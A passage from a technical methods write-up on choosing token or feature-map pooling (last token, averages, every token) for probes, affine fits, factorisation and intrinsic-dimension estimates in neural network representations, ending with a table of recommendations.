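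These reasons are good for studying a model's next prediction but weaker for studying a property of the whole text. The last token is often a punctuation mark. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that steering vectors for a text's language worked better when computed from token averages than from last tokens, and suggests that punctuation and position affect the last token too much. Nearly every word indicates the language of a text, so averaging should help. Averaging over 100 tokens with independent noise raises the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold for a signal present in every token, but lowers it tenfold for a signal present only in the last token.

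The difference can also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeated its analysis of colour descriptions with several kinds of pooling. Averages and maxima over tokens gave similar results in all the model families, but last-token results could be unstable and varied between models. A difference between two models at the last token is therefore weak evidence that they represent a concept differently. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) mainly uses the last token but also checks averages, which is a sensible precaution.

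When averaging does better, it may be because one part of the text contains most of the information or because the combination of several parts matters. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) separates these explanations for texts of 128 generated tokens by mixing representations from different parts of the sequence. A simpler first step is to plot a probe's accuracy at each token position.

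Averaging over tokens can cause a problem when texts differ in length. If tokens vary independently around a common mean, the average for a 10-token text typically lies about three times as far from that mean as the average for a 100-token text. A nonlinear probe could use this distance to tell short texts from long ones, and distances between texts would partly reflect their lengths. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over each protein sequence because the sequences differed in length, so it would be worth checking whether their ID estimates change when all the proteins are about equally long.

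Using every token gives far more rows, but tokens from the same text are no more independent than positions in the same image. Common words also produce duplicate vectors, which can ruin the TwoNN estimate. Before the first layer, every occurrence of "the" has the same vector, apart from any information about its position. Using only the last token causes the same problem if every prompt ends with a question mark.

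### Recommendations for each measurement

| Measurement | Feature maps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | Positions as samples | Every token |
| Affine fit of a layer | Patches as samples | Every token, for layers that process tokens separately |
| Intrinsic dimension | Flattened maps, or averages if location should not count | One token per text |
| Linear and nonlinear probes | Averages and flattened maps | The token where the model needs the property, and averages |

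For factorisation, k should be reported as a share of the number of channels, because layers with more channels allow higher ranks. Comparing the ReLU masks at matching positions directly is a better way to test whether a layer is linear on whole images.

An affine fit needs many more patches or tokens than each input vector has dimensions, and they should come from many different images or texts. Researchers should hold out whole images or texts for testing, because randomly chosen positions would still have neighbours in the training data. An affine fit of an attention layer is harder to interpret, since the layer's output at one token also depends on the other tokens.

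To measure the ID of the filters' local representations rather than of whole images, a researcher can take one random position from each image. In a language model, the chosen token should have the same role in every text, such as the name of a place or the end of a question.

If a well-regularised probe on flattened maps beats one on averages on new images, the location of the activity probably matters for the property. A comparison between linear and nonlinear probes should use the same treatment for both, and ideally be repeated with more than one treatment. In the two-position example, an MLP can recover whether x and y have the same sign perfectly from the flattened inputs but only partly from the averaged ones, so the measured gap between linear and nonlinear probes depends on the pooling as well as the layer.
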